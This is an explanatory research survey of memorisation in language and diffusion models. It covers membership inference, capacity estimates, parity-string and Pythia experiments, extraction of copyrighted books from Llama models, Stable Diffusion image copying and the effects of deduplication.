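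Stronger methods are better at telling training texts from held-out ones. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 extra models for each test, each on a random half of the available texts. They then compared a model's loss on a text with the losses of models that had and had not trained on it. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random held-out one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained once on 20 tokens per parameter, AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. But when they kept the dataset fixed, the attack worked better on larger models, as the capacity account predicts.

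Dataset size affected AUC less regularly than the law implies. For a model with 140 million parameters, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was lower for much smaller and much larger datasets. Each model made only one pass through its data, so the models with the smallest datasets had probably trained too little to memorise much.

The method could detect training texts that were very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

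Banaei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for OLMo 2 1B, which trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. For documents the model had seen once, detection methods without a reference model had an AUC within 0.07 of chance. Comparison with an almost identical model that had not seen the document raised AUC to 0.767, but identified only 3.8% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. But pooling evidence from 13 matched pairs of documents was enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time. So the law of Morris and colleagues describes how little a text's loss alone shows about whether a model trained on it.

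### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

That is 0.002 bits per training token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If a good reference model has an average loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the training text contains about 43 trillion bits, or 5.4 terabytes, even after compression, which is 1,500 times the model's capacity. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, because a model that used all 16 bits of every parameter would still be more than 300 times too small.

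However, the limit applies to the total, and a model need not divide its capacity evenly among texts. *The Great Gatsby* has roughly 65,000 tokens, so at 2.9 bits each it would take up about 24 kilobytes. A model with 3.6 gigabytes of capacity could hold 150,000 books of that length if it stored nothing else. A model that stores an average of 0.002 bits per token could therefore store some texts completely and almost nothing of the rest.

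We can check this reasoning against the OLMo experiment. The average gain from a single exposure was 0.0221 nats per token, or 0.032 bits. Storing that much about each of the 4 trillion training tokens would take about 130 billion bits, around 35 times what a billion parameters can hold. Storing it for only the last 50 billion tokens would take 1.6 billion bits, less than half of the model's capacity. The calculation assumes that the texts have little in common, but it fits the evidence that traces of earlier texts fade as training continues.

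### Why other experiments find smaller capacities

Two studies from 2026 measured capacity in other ways and got lower figures:

| Study | What the model had to predict | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | every token of random 64-token strings | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | the last part of random three-part facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | one random label after four random tokens | about 0.8 |

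Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as stored. For the random strings, every token the model predicts adds to the total. Song and Ye gave their models four random tokens and counted only the label that followed, which carries about 7 bits. A model has to tell the inputs apart to find the right label, but the capacity it uses for that is not included in the total.

Their training procedure also discouraged memorisation. At each step, it switched off a random fifth of certain internal values and shrank all the weights, two common ways to prevent overfitting. Training ended once the loss stopped improving. The networks were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Song and Ye describe their figure as the storage these networks achieved, not as an upper limit, so it does not contradict the estimate of 3.6. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time to measure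 how much each contributes.

Basareh and colleagues trained networks on facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the last part chosen at random. They searched for the narrowest network that could learn every fact, and found that its width had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They suggest that language models may have much more capacity than earlier studies estimated. That conclusion looks too strong, because each new name also needs its own row in a table of parameters. This table made up 99% of the network for their largest dataset, which had 49,920 facts. When all the parameters are counted, capacity levelled off at about 2.2 bits per parameter.

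The network size needed in their experiments also depended on architecture and tuning. To learn 6,240 facts, a network based on GPT-2 needed a width of about 14, while one based on the newer OLMo 3 needed only 6. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks had to be much larger. With full tuning, the networks could also use regularities in the data, so a smaller network was enough if every fact of the form "A is a sibling of B" came with "B is a sibling of A".

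Training time may matter most for real language models. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. Song and Ye found that the time needed to memorise random data grew exponentially with the fraction of capacity the data would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data to fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. A large language model sees most of its texts only once, so it probably stores much less about them than its capacity would allow.

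## Do language models learn general patterns first and copy later, as diffusion models do?

Language models learn general patterns first and copy later in small experiments that repeat the same data many times. GPT-style models trained on strings with a hidden rule learned the rule before they started copying, and the time before copying grew roughly in proportion to the training set size, n. But they started copying far sooner than diffusion models of similar size. Large language models trained on web text don't follow a single order. The Pythia models' loss on texts they could eventually reproduce was already unusually low before they had finished learning basic grammar.

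### Strings with a hidden rule

With real text, there is no exact test of whether a model has learned the general patterns. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu therefore used strings of 36 bits (zeros and ones) that obey a parity rule. They divided each string into groups of G bits and required every group to contain an even number of ones. When G is 3, the permitted groups are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and one wrong bit anywhere makes the whole string invalid. A larger G makes the rule harder to learn, because the model has to combine all G bits to tell whether a group is valid.

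The team trained two kinds of transformer on the same strings. The diffusion model, with 16.5 million parameters, treated each string as a black-and-white image of 6 × 6 pixels and removed Gaussian noise from it. The GPT model, with about 22 million parameters, wrote the bits from left to right. Both had six layers and trained in batches of 256, in most runs on 4,096 different strings. At regular intervals the team generated 2,048 outputs and looked for two moments:

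- The rule-learning time is the first step at which more than 90% of outputs obey the rule in every group. It corresponds to the generalisation time, τ_gen, of the image experiments.
- The onset of copying, τ_mem, is the first step at which more than 10% of outputs exactly match a training string.

Chance matches hardly affect the second measure. With groups of three there are 16.8 million valid strings, so a model that sampled them uniformly would produce one of the 4,096 training strings about once in 4,000 outputs.

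### Harder rules delay learning but not copying

For the diffusion model, the rule-learning time depended strongly on G:

| Bits per group | Valid strings | Rule-learning time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262,144 | about 1,000 steps |
| 3 | 16.8 million | about 10,000 |
| 4 | 134 million | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 1.1 billion | about 100,000, but some runs failed |
| 9 or more | over 4 billion | not within 1 million |

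The model began copying at about the same time for every rule, including those it never learned. The fit across all the rules was τ_mem ≈ 35n^1.14, or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 strings. Larger datasets strongly delayed copying but had little effect on how long the model took to learn a rule.

When the rule is hard and the dataset is small, a model can therefore start copying before it learns the rule, the reverse of the usual order. With groups of six and only 1,024 or 2,048 strings, the diffusion model started copying and never learned the rule. Its outputs became valid only to the extent that they were copies. With 4,096 to 16,384 strings, it learned the rule. Wang, Finn and Liu conclude that a larger dataset gives the model more time to learn a hard rule before copying takes over.

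Their repeated runs complicate this explanation, since some fail because the rule is hard to find. With 65,536 strings, only one of three runs learned the six-bit rule within a million steps. The fitted onset of copying for that dataset is about 11 million steps, so copying cannot have stopped the other two.

A model could follow the rule by learning the list of permitted six-bit groups, without learning to distinguish even from odd. There are only 32 such groups, and each appears about 770 times in a training set of 4,096 strings. Most of the new strings the models produced were new combinations of groups from the training data.

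Results were similar for other rules. The diffusion model needed only about 1,000 steps to learn that every string must contain a fixed number of ones, even though this rule involves all 36 bits. A count is a simple sum, whereas parity depends on the product of the bits when they are written as +1 and −1. Copying began at about the same time as before. Changing how the data was encoded had a larger effect. In small Sudoku grids, using a separate on-off value for each possible digit instead of one number per cell greatly reduced copying over the same training time.

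### Why GPT models copy sooner

The GPT model also learned the easier rules before it copied, and its onset of copying was again nearly independent of the rule. The fit was τ_mem ≈ 2.1n^0.97. For 4,096 strings, the two fits give:

| | Diffusion model | GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of copying | 460,000 steps | 6,700 steps |
| Presentations per string by then | 29,000 | 420 |

Once copying began, copies made up most of the GPT model's outputs within a few thousand steps, whereas the diffusion model's share of copies was still rising at the end of training. The GPT model also learned the rule faster, but it started copying sooner afterwards than the diffusion model did. With groups of six, the time it took to learn the rule varied from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps between runs, so rule learning and copying could nearly coincide.

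The GPT model's loss at each position in the string shows what it was learning. When it learned the rule, its predictions improved on the last bit of each group, which follows from the others. When it started to memorise, the training and held-out losses diverged at every position after about the eleventh, probably because that is where the opening bits start to identify a particular training string. With groups of six, there are 1,024 valid openings of eleven bits, so about four of the 4,096 training strings share each one, and a few bits later usually only one string still matches.

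Wang, Finn and Liu suggest that the diffusion model copies later because it trains on a different noisy version of a string each time, whereas the GPT model trains on the same openings repeatedly. Experiments with real text offer some indirect support. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens of web text, using nearly the same network for each. The autoregressive models reached their lowest held-out loss with 50 passes through the data, and the diffusion models, which fill in hidden words, reached theirs with 500. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast on 50 million tokens, where the autoregressive model began to overfit after 14,000 steps while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. According to *Diffusion Language Models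 are Super Data Learners* (2025), diffusion models for text also overfit eventually, later with more data and earlier with more parameters.

It is less clear whether the noise itself causes the delay. When Prabhudesai and colleagues hid random input tokens from an autoregressive model, it overfitted as before. Training it to predict the tokens in 16 different orders brought its held-out loss close to the diffusion model's, which suggests that the variety of prediction tasks matters more. But in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed the lowest held-out loss from epoch 16 to epoch 28 by replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones. Hiding 15% of the tokens delayed it just as long. The two teams hid tokens in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. Both teams measured overfitting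 rather than counting copies, so the explanation for the nearly seventyfold difference on parity strings remains a hypothesis.

### Early separation in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues found a different order in the Pythia models. For each model, they compared four groups of 32 passages. The finished model could recite the passages in two of the groups. In one of these, each passage had more than five copies in the training data, and in the other, each had five or fewer. The two control groups covered the same ranges of copies but contained passages the model could not recite.

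In Pythia-1B, the loss on the duplicated passages diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on the rare passages diverged by step 1,000. Eichin and colleagues also ran BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Scores kept rising until between steps 5,000 and 10,000. They conclude that memorisation develops during, or even before, basic generalisation.

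This conclusion is doubtful for the rare passages. Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through training. If copies are spread evenly, the chance that a passage has appeared in training by then is about 5% for a passage with five copies and 1% for a passage with one. Most of the rare passages were therefore already easier to predict than the controls before the model had trained on them. The team chose these passages because the finished model could recite them, which favours standard wording and passages with near-duplicates elsewhere. The team filtered out code and repetitive text, but that would not remove every template.

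Two retraining experiments show how large this effect can be. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers searched for passages that a partly trained OLMo 2 1B could complete exactly for 25 tokens. They removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 of these passages from the training data and trained another model, which could still complete a significant fraction of them. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports the same result from a similar experiment. Near-duplicates probably remained in the data, so the models may have memorised those instead.

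The early separation is better evidence of memorisation for heavily duplicated passages than for others. But even a passage with 1,000 copies would have appeared in training only two or three times by step 256, so predictable wording may explain part of that gap too.

### Why some texts need reinforcement

To explain how the model keeps these passages, Eichin and colleagues split each change in a passage's loss into contributions from different parts of the training update. One part comes from the passage itself, if it is in the batch. Others come from the rest of the batch and from weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. For each part,

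change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment).

Sensitivity is how steeply the passage's loss changes as the parameters move. Update size is how far that part of the update moves the parameters. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the movement lowers the passage's loss.

Suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2. When it appears in a batch, its own part of the update has a size of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, so its loss falls by 0.006. At every step, the other examples contribute an update of size 0.05 with an alignment of −0.001, which raises the passage's loss by 0.0001. After 60 steps, these increases cancel the original reduction unless the passage has appeared again. If the alignment with other examples were zero, the reduction would last.

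The measurements suggest that duplicated passages resemble the first case and rare ones the second:

| Passages | Alignment with their own updates | Alignment with other data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited, more than five copies | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative, and falling through training |
| Recited, five copies or fewer | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Controls | about 0.18 | near zero |

The model partly forgets the duplicated passages between appearances, mostly in the lower layers of the network, so they need repetition to stay memorised. Updates from other data barely affect the rare memorised passages, but this cannot fully explain why the model memorised them, because the same is true of the controls. A more informative difference is that the rare memorised passages align more strongly with their own updates than the controls do. There may also be a selection effect, since a rare passage that other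 updates had erased would not be among those the finished model could recite.

The alignments are estimates. The Pythia developers did not publish the optimiser's internal state, which affects the size and direction of each update, so Eichin and colleagues reconstructed part of it and left out the rest. They also inserted the passages into simulated batches at saved checkpoints instead of tracing their real appearances in training.

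Two further tests support the analysis. A simple classifier predicted with 90.6% accuracy whether the finished model would recite a passage, using the passage's loss at step 10,000 and the quantities from the decomposition, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. When the team set the most influential 0.002% of Pythia-1B's parameters to zero, the model could no longer recite the passages, while its loss on the controls rose only modestly.

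### Do larger models memorise faster?

In a 2022 study of memorisation before overfitting, Tirumala and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, larger models needed fewer passes to predict 90% of the training tokens correctly, even when all the models used the same learning rate. The models memorised nouns and numbers first, perhaps because these help to identify a particular passage.

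Tirumala and colleagues also measured forgetting by training a model once on a held-out batch and then returning to the ordinary data. Accuracy on that batch fell quickly and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models. The researchers took this to mean that larger models forget less. But larger models also predict unseen text better, so memory may not explain all of the difference.

Eichin and colleagues also find that larger models forget less, and their evidence is more direct. In larger Pythia models, updates from other data and weight decay did less to erase the duplicated passages. They say their results contradict Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise faster, but their design is poorly suited to testing this. They used a different set of passages for each model, drawn from those it could eventually recite. A larger model can recite harder passages, which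 may take longer to memorise. The parity experiments, which trained every model on the same kind of data, support Tirumala and colleagues. A GPT model with 86 million parameters began to copy 4,096 strings after about 3,400 steps, half as many as the 22-million-parameter model needed.

### One schedule or many?

The parity and Pythia results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different events. The parity experiments define the start of copying as the point when a tenth of all outputs are copies. A large language model would probably never reach that threshold in ordinary use, however many passages it could recite when prompted. The Pythia study dates memorisation from the first difference in loss, which appears earlier. In the parity models, training and held-out losses also separated before copying began, and even the diffusion model's new strings were already moving closer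 to the training set.

Under a looser definition, memorisation can even come first. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that benchmark scores improved some time after the model had "memorised" related training data. They counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. OLMoE went through its data roughly once, so a text could meet this test before the model had trained on it, and the result is therefore little evidence about copying.

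The data also differ. Every parity string came up equally often, so a single onset time applies to all of them. In a web corpus, some texts are repeated more often than others, so a model may memorise a much-copied software licence while it is still learning grammar and never memorise an ordinary article. Repetition can explain this even if diffusion and language models learn in the same way. This explanation also fits the finding that text diffusion models started copying after a time proportional to n when they were trained on passages that all came up equally often.

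When texts have equal numbers of copies, language models seem to learn general patterns first, and this seems to help them copy. Later Pythia checkpoints memorised inserted text better than earlier ones, even when Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens, which left little grammar to exploit. Previous memorisation may also help. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models that memorised a series of random strings learned each new one faster and forgot the old ones more slowly. But early memorisation can fade, as it did in the timing runs by Wei and colleagues.

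## If large datasets delay copying, why do large models still copy some works?

A large dataset delays copying most for examples that make up a tiny share of it, such as an ordinary photograph or paragraph. But a famous book or stock photograph can occur hundreds of times in data collected from the web, and large models can reproduce some of these works almost completely. It is less clear which examples a model copies first among those that occur only once. According to older arguments, it copies the most unusual ones first, but a 2026 experiment found that diffusion models copied the most typical ones first.

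### Near-copies in Stable Diffusion

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, took 9,000 random captions from a subset of Stable Diffusion's training data and generated an image from each. They used SSCD, the copy-detection network, to search the subset's 12 million images for the closest match to each output. About 170 outputs (1.88%) had a similarity above 0.5. Some of these repeated only an object or a background in an otherwise new picture, so the rate of whole-image copying was lower. But the subset was less than 0.6% of the training data, so the search must also have missed copies of images outside it.

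None of the outputs matched the image whose caption had prompted it. Certain phrases led the model to copy from other training images instead. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", the model generated the same sofa about 20% of the time, probably because a shop had advertised many different prints above one sofa.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which found the copied photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, searched for whole-image copies. It took the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Different random starts normally produce different pictures, so at least ten nearly identical pictures from one caption suggested a copy. A strict pixel-distance test identified 94 copies, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the images tried, even though these were the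 images most likely to be copied. Most of the copied images had at least 100 duplicates.

With the same method, they found copies of 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated training images of Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. They conclude that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because the 1,000 most-duplicated images in a collection have more duplicates on average than the top 350,000.

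Evidence on newer image models is thin. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that produce copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports a trial of 500 such prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.0. Only 39 gave a similarity above 0.3, a much looser threshold than 0.5. Researchers had collected the prompts for earlier versions, so the newer model may have memorised other images that these prompts do not reproduce.

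### Two hundred books and fourteen models

For text, the most detailed evidence concerns books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. The team drew half of the 200 at random and chose the other half to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

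They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated its probability of producing the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counts as extractable if the probability is at least 0.001, and a book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable continuation. Coverage is a generous measure because a character counts as covered even if only one of the many continuations containing it is extractable.

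At that threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively 100% for George Orwell's *1984*, but below 2% for most of the 200 books. Other models did far worse on the same books, as the results for stricter thresholds show:

| Book and model | Probability of at least 0.01 | At least 0.1 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
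| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A model can have memorised much of a book even when its measured coverage is low, because longer prompts can draw out more of the text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

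Guessing cannot explain these results, because when the team tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

Every prompt in the test contains real text from the book, so high coverage also does not mean that a model can recite a book in one go. But given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with differences mostly in formatting and spelling. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting books from production language models* that production systems, which the public can use only through a company's service, have also reproduced long passages.

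An average over the whole collection hides how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% on random passages from Books3, but it had memorised little or nothing of most books and nearly all of a few. The rate would be the same if it had memorised 0.6% of every book, or 1,200 books completely and nothing of the other 198,800. An author can therefore learn little from a low average about whether a particular book was memorised.

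Popularity probably explains much of the difference between books. The seven largest models all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that the team found repeated across the internet. However, the team did not know how many copies of each book the models had trained on. Popularity cannot explain why Llama 3.1 70B memorised so much more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B, which is nearly the same size and also from Meta. The newer model trained on far more text, which by itself should have made the book a smaller share of the training data. Meta may have included more copies of the book or trained on it more often.

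### Duplicates get a larger share of the training

The rule that copying begins after a time proportional to n assumes that every example occurs equally often. In a collection of 2 billion images, a photograph with 1,000 copies has the same share of the loss as a unique photograph among 2 million. Duplication matters only when it is uneven. Somepalli and colleagues point out that duplicating every image 1,000 times should change nothing if the number of updates stays the same.

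In the subset studied, the training images that Stable Diffusion matched most closely (similarity above 0.5) had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image. So duplication made copying more likely, but many duplicated images were not copied.

Duplicates alone don't make copying start early enough either. With two million images, copying would begin after 20 million steps, even at ten steps per image, the lowest figure from the experiments on greyscale faces. Captions probably account for some of the remaining gap. A small model trained on all of CIFAR-10 produced mostly copies once every image had its own label, because each label then identified a single image. Similarly, when a caption names one person and comes with 1,000 copies of the same photograph, the model has almost no other images to learn from for that caption. Somepalli and colleagues also suspect that captions,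 uneven duplication and long training combine to cause copying.

Experiments that remove duplicates are the best evidence that they matter. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, examined C4, a large collection of web text. Its developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence still occurred 61,036 times. The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on two cleaned versions. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt, and they measured the share of tokens that belonged to exact copies of at least 50 tokens:

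| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Cleaning cut copying roughly tenfold after one pass, and the cleaned models predicted new text at least about as well as the original one.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a text with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a text with one. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would generate the text with ten copies only ten times as often. Over this range, the rate grows roughly as the cube of the number of copies. This may be because each exposure multiplies a passage's probability by a roughly constant factor, as it did in the experiments that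 inserted documents into OLMo's training. Standard wording may add to the effect.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that doubling the passes over the data only tripled the rate, however many copies a text had. If the cube rule held, doubling the copies would multiply the rate by eight. Both changes double how often the model is trained on the text, but only extra copies raise the text's share of the loss, which may be why they have a larger effect. The comparison is rough because texts with different numbers of copies also differ in other ways.

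To test the effect of cleaning, Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data. The one trained without repeated strings reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Some of the remaining strings probably had near-duplicates that the cleaning had missed.

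Removing duplicates helped much less in a small image collection. Nasr and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, searched about a million outputs, and found copies of 1,280 different training images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images and retrained, they found copies of 986. Diffusion models can therefore copy images that have no close duplicate, at least when the dataset is this small.

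Different models copy many of the same images. An adversarial network trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced 361 training images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 that diffusion models reproduced, compared with about ten expected by chance. Duplicates may account for part of this overlap, but some images also seem easier to memorise than others.

### The case for outliers

Research on classifiers gives one reason to expect models to memorise unusual examples first. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that natural data has a long tail of rare types, each with only one or a few examples. Suppose a collection of cat photographs contains a single hairless cat. Learning from the furry cats does not help a classifier label this one, so it has to memorise the photograph. Memorising it may also help the classifier label the next hairless cat. The classifier does not need to memorise the typical photographs,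 because the general pattern already gives the right label.

Unusual examples also have the most influence on later training updates, because they account for most of the remaining loss once a model has learned the general patterns.

For diffusion models there is also a geometric argument. In the energy landscape of Pham and colleagues, an isolated image should have a more distinct basin (the region from which generation leads back to it) than an image with similar ones nearby. For example, take three training images of one pixel each, with values −1, 0.8 and 1, and a noise level of 0.3. Given a noisy pixel of −1, the exact denoiser returns −1.00, because no other image is near. Given a noisy pixel of 1, it returns 0.91, a blend of 0.8 and 1. However, this calculation assumes that the model has already learned the empirical score, so it does not show which part of that score a network learns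 first.

Experiments offer some support for this. In the text model that Morris and colleagues filled beyond its capacity, the most strongly memorised sequences were mostly in rare languages. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* reports that models begin to memorise random strings sooner when the tokens are more varied. Nasr and colleagues found that the training images easiest to identify by their loss in their CIFAR-10 models all looked very unlike the rest of the collection. When they inserted images of pure random noise, some reached the highest possible exposure score after only two insertions.

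To see whether large models copy outliers, Nasr and colleagues selected the training images that were farthest from their nearest neighbours. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most isolated images, and all three were unique in its training data, which shows that a large model can copy an image that it was trained on without duplicates. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The team did not test the same number of typical, unique images, so the Imagen result is not evidence that outliers are more at risk.

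### Strings made of common parts

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested this directly with their artificial grammar. Each string starts as one of six symbols. Each round replaces every symbol with two others, following one of the four rules permitted for that symbol, so the string has 16 symbols after four rounds. This structure imitates that of photographs, where a face contains eyes and an eye contains an iris.

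In one of the four rounds, some rules were more popular than others. The probability of a rule was proportional to 1/rᵅ, where r is its rank from 1 to 4. When α = 1, the four rules had probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The last round involved eight choices, so a string that used the most popular rule every time was 4⁸, or 65,536, times as probable as one that always used the least popular. All 20,000 training strings were different, so a string was common only because its parts were common.

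The team trained diffusion models with 25 million and 409 million parameters and generated 100,000 strings at each checkpoint. They recorded when each training string first appeared among the outputs. On average, the more probable a string was under the grammar, the earlier the model copied it. This held when the popular rules were in the second, third or fourth round, but not in the first, where a single choice sets the broad type of the whole string.

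The result extends the explanation based on duplicates. Common strings are not duplicated in full, but their parts recur in many other training strings, and each recurrence helps the model learn them, while rare strings get less of this help. Removing duplicates therefore does not protect all the remaining examples equally.

The order is probably due partly to the measure. Common strings are more frequent in the true distribution, whereas all 20,000 strings are equally frequent in the empirical one. While a model is shifting from the true distribution to the empirical one, it will generate common strings more often. They would then tend to appear first in a limited sample even if the model had stored rare strings just as well.

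If models copy rare examples last, a dataset with many of them should take longer to memorise. The team confirmed this by varying α. A smaller α makes the rules more equally popular, which gives the data a heavier tail of rare strings, and models trained on such data copied later. The delay was longest when the uneven rules were in the first round. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because a string contains only one first-round choice but eight last-round ones, so the model trains on fewer examples of each rare feature.

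Rare types in the first round delayed copying the most, but within those datasets the model did not copy common strings before rare ones. Something other than the late copying of rare strings must therefore contribute to the delay, but the team does not establish what.

### Faces with common features

To check the result on real images, the team trained a diffusion model with 109 million parameters on 10,000 CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels. People had labelled every photograph with attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". The team used 38 of these attributes to estimate how probable each combination was, including pairs that tend to occur together. They generated 50,000 faces at each checkpoint and identified copies with the one-third rule.

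Faces with common combinations of attributes again appeared earlier than faces with rare ones. This result is more convincing because the one-third rule should, if anything, have made copies of unusual faces easier to detect. An unusual face tends to have no close neighbours in the training set, so an output near it easily passes the test. A typical face has many neighbours, so its copies are more likely to fail. The pattern was less regular in a second experiment with 1,000 faces, where the model eventually copied 98% of the time. The attributes also leave out much of what makes a photograph unusual, such as a strange background or camera angle.

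### Parts before wholes

The models copied parts of training strings, which the team calls partial memorisation, before they copied whole strings. The team looked at the two eight-symbol halves of each string. The grammar permits 98,304 different halves, and 20,000 training strings can contain at most 40,000 of them, about 41%, so a generated half could match one in the training data by chance. To correct for these matches, the team used λ, the estimated share of copied outputs.

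λ for half-strings rose before any whole copies appeared, and it rose most for halves built with the most popular rule. In the smallest model the two measures came apart. Barely 10% of its outputs were whole copies even after 100,000 passes over the data, but it was clearly copying halves. A test that looks only for whole copies would have missed most of this.

As copying began, the models also used the most common rule more often than the grammar does and the rarer ones less often. The team calls this overuse "slop", after the complaint that generated text and images are bland and repetitive. They also found it in generated faces, which had increasingly common combinations of attributes after image quality had levelled off and before most copying began. This phase lasted longer in a smaller model with 63 million parameters, although that model copied later.

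Stable Diffusion's sofa may be an example of partial copying in a large model. If a shop photographed many prints above the same sofa, the sofa appeared many times even though each complete image was different, and a search for duplicate images might have missed it.

### How both findings could be true

The studies that find more memorisation of outliers mostly measure how much a model has stored about an example, while the grammar experiment measures when the model first outputs it. These measures can rank examples in opposite orders. Suppose a model that has learned only the general patterns needs 60 bits to encode a typical passage and 200 bits to encode an odd one. If training stores 60 bits about each, the model can reproduce the typical passage but has only a 1 in 2¹⁴⁰ chance of producing the odd one. With more training, it might store 200 bits about the odd passage and reproduce that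 too. It would then have memorised more than three times as much information about the odd passage, although it copied the typical one first.

For a similar reason, a membership test can identify an image as training data even when the model can't reproduce it. Training may lower the model's loss on a strange image much more than on a typical one, yet leave the model far from able to generate it.

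Classifiers also perform a different task. A classifier can label a typical photograph correctly without storing it, so it needs to memorise only the unusual ones. To copy even the most typical photograph, a diffusion model has to store some of its details, but there are fewer to store if the model has already learned the features common to many photographs.

The grammar results may not apply to outliers as extreme as those that Nasr and colleagues selected. A rare string in the grammar still follows every rule and shares its vocabulary with the other strings. A noise image or a passage in a rare language shares almost nothing with the rest of the data, so learning it may depend much less on parts shared with other examples.

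Finally, both experiments that found models memorise typical examples before unusual ones used diffusion models. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues say it is an open question whether models that predict the next token memorise examples in the same order. The first few words of an unusual text may be enough to identify it, whereas many texts can share a common opening. This could make unusual texts easier for these models to reproduce from a prompt, even if they would almost never write them unprompted.

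## What else delays copying, and at what cost?

A smaller network and smaller batches also delay copying in diffusion models. A large learning rate, or a network that works on small image patches, makes it harder for training to reach a solution that copies. Developers can also stop training early, train on noisier images or, for text, leave some tokens out of the loss. On small datasets these methods can remove most copies, but they may reduce coherence or image quality, or require extra training, and none guarantees that a model will not copy.

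### Four settings on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 images, varying one of four settings at a time: the number of training images (2,048 to 16,384), the number of parameters (3 to 201 million), the batch size (16 to 128 images) and the learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0004). In each run they looked for the step at which the training and held-out losses separated, and measured how fast copies then spread and the best image quality before that step.

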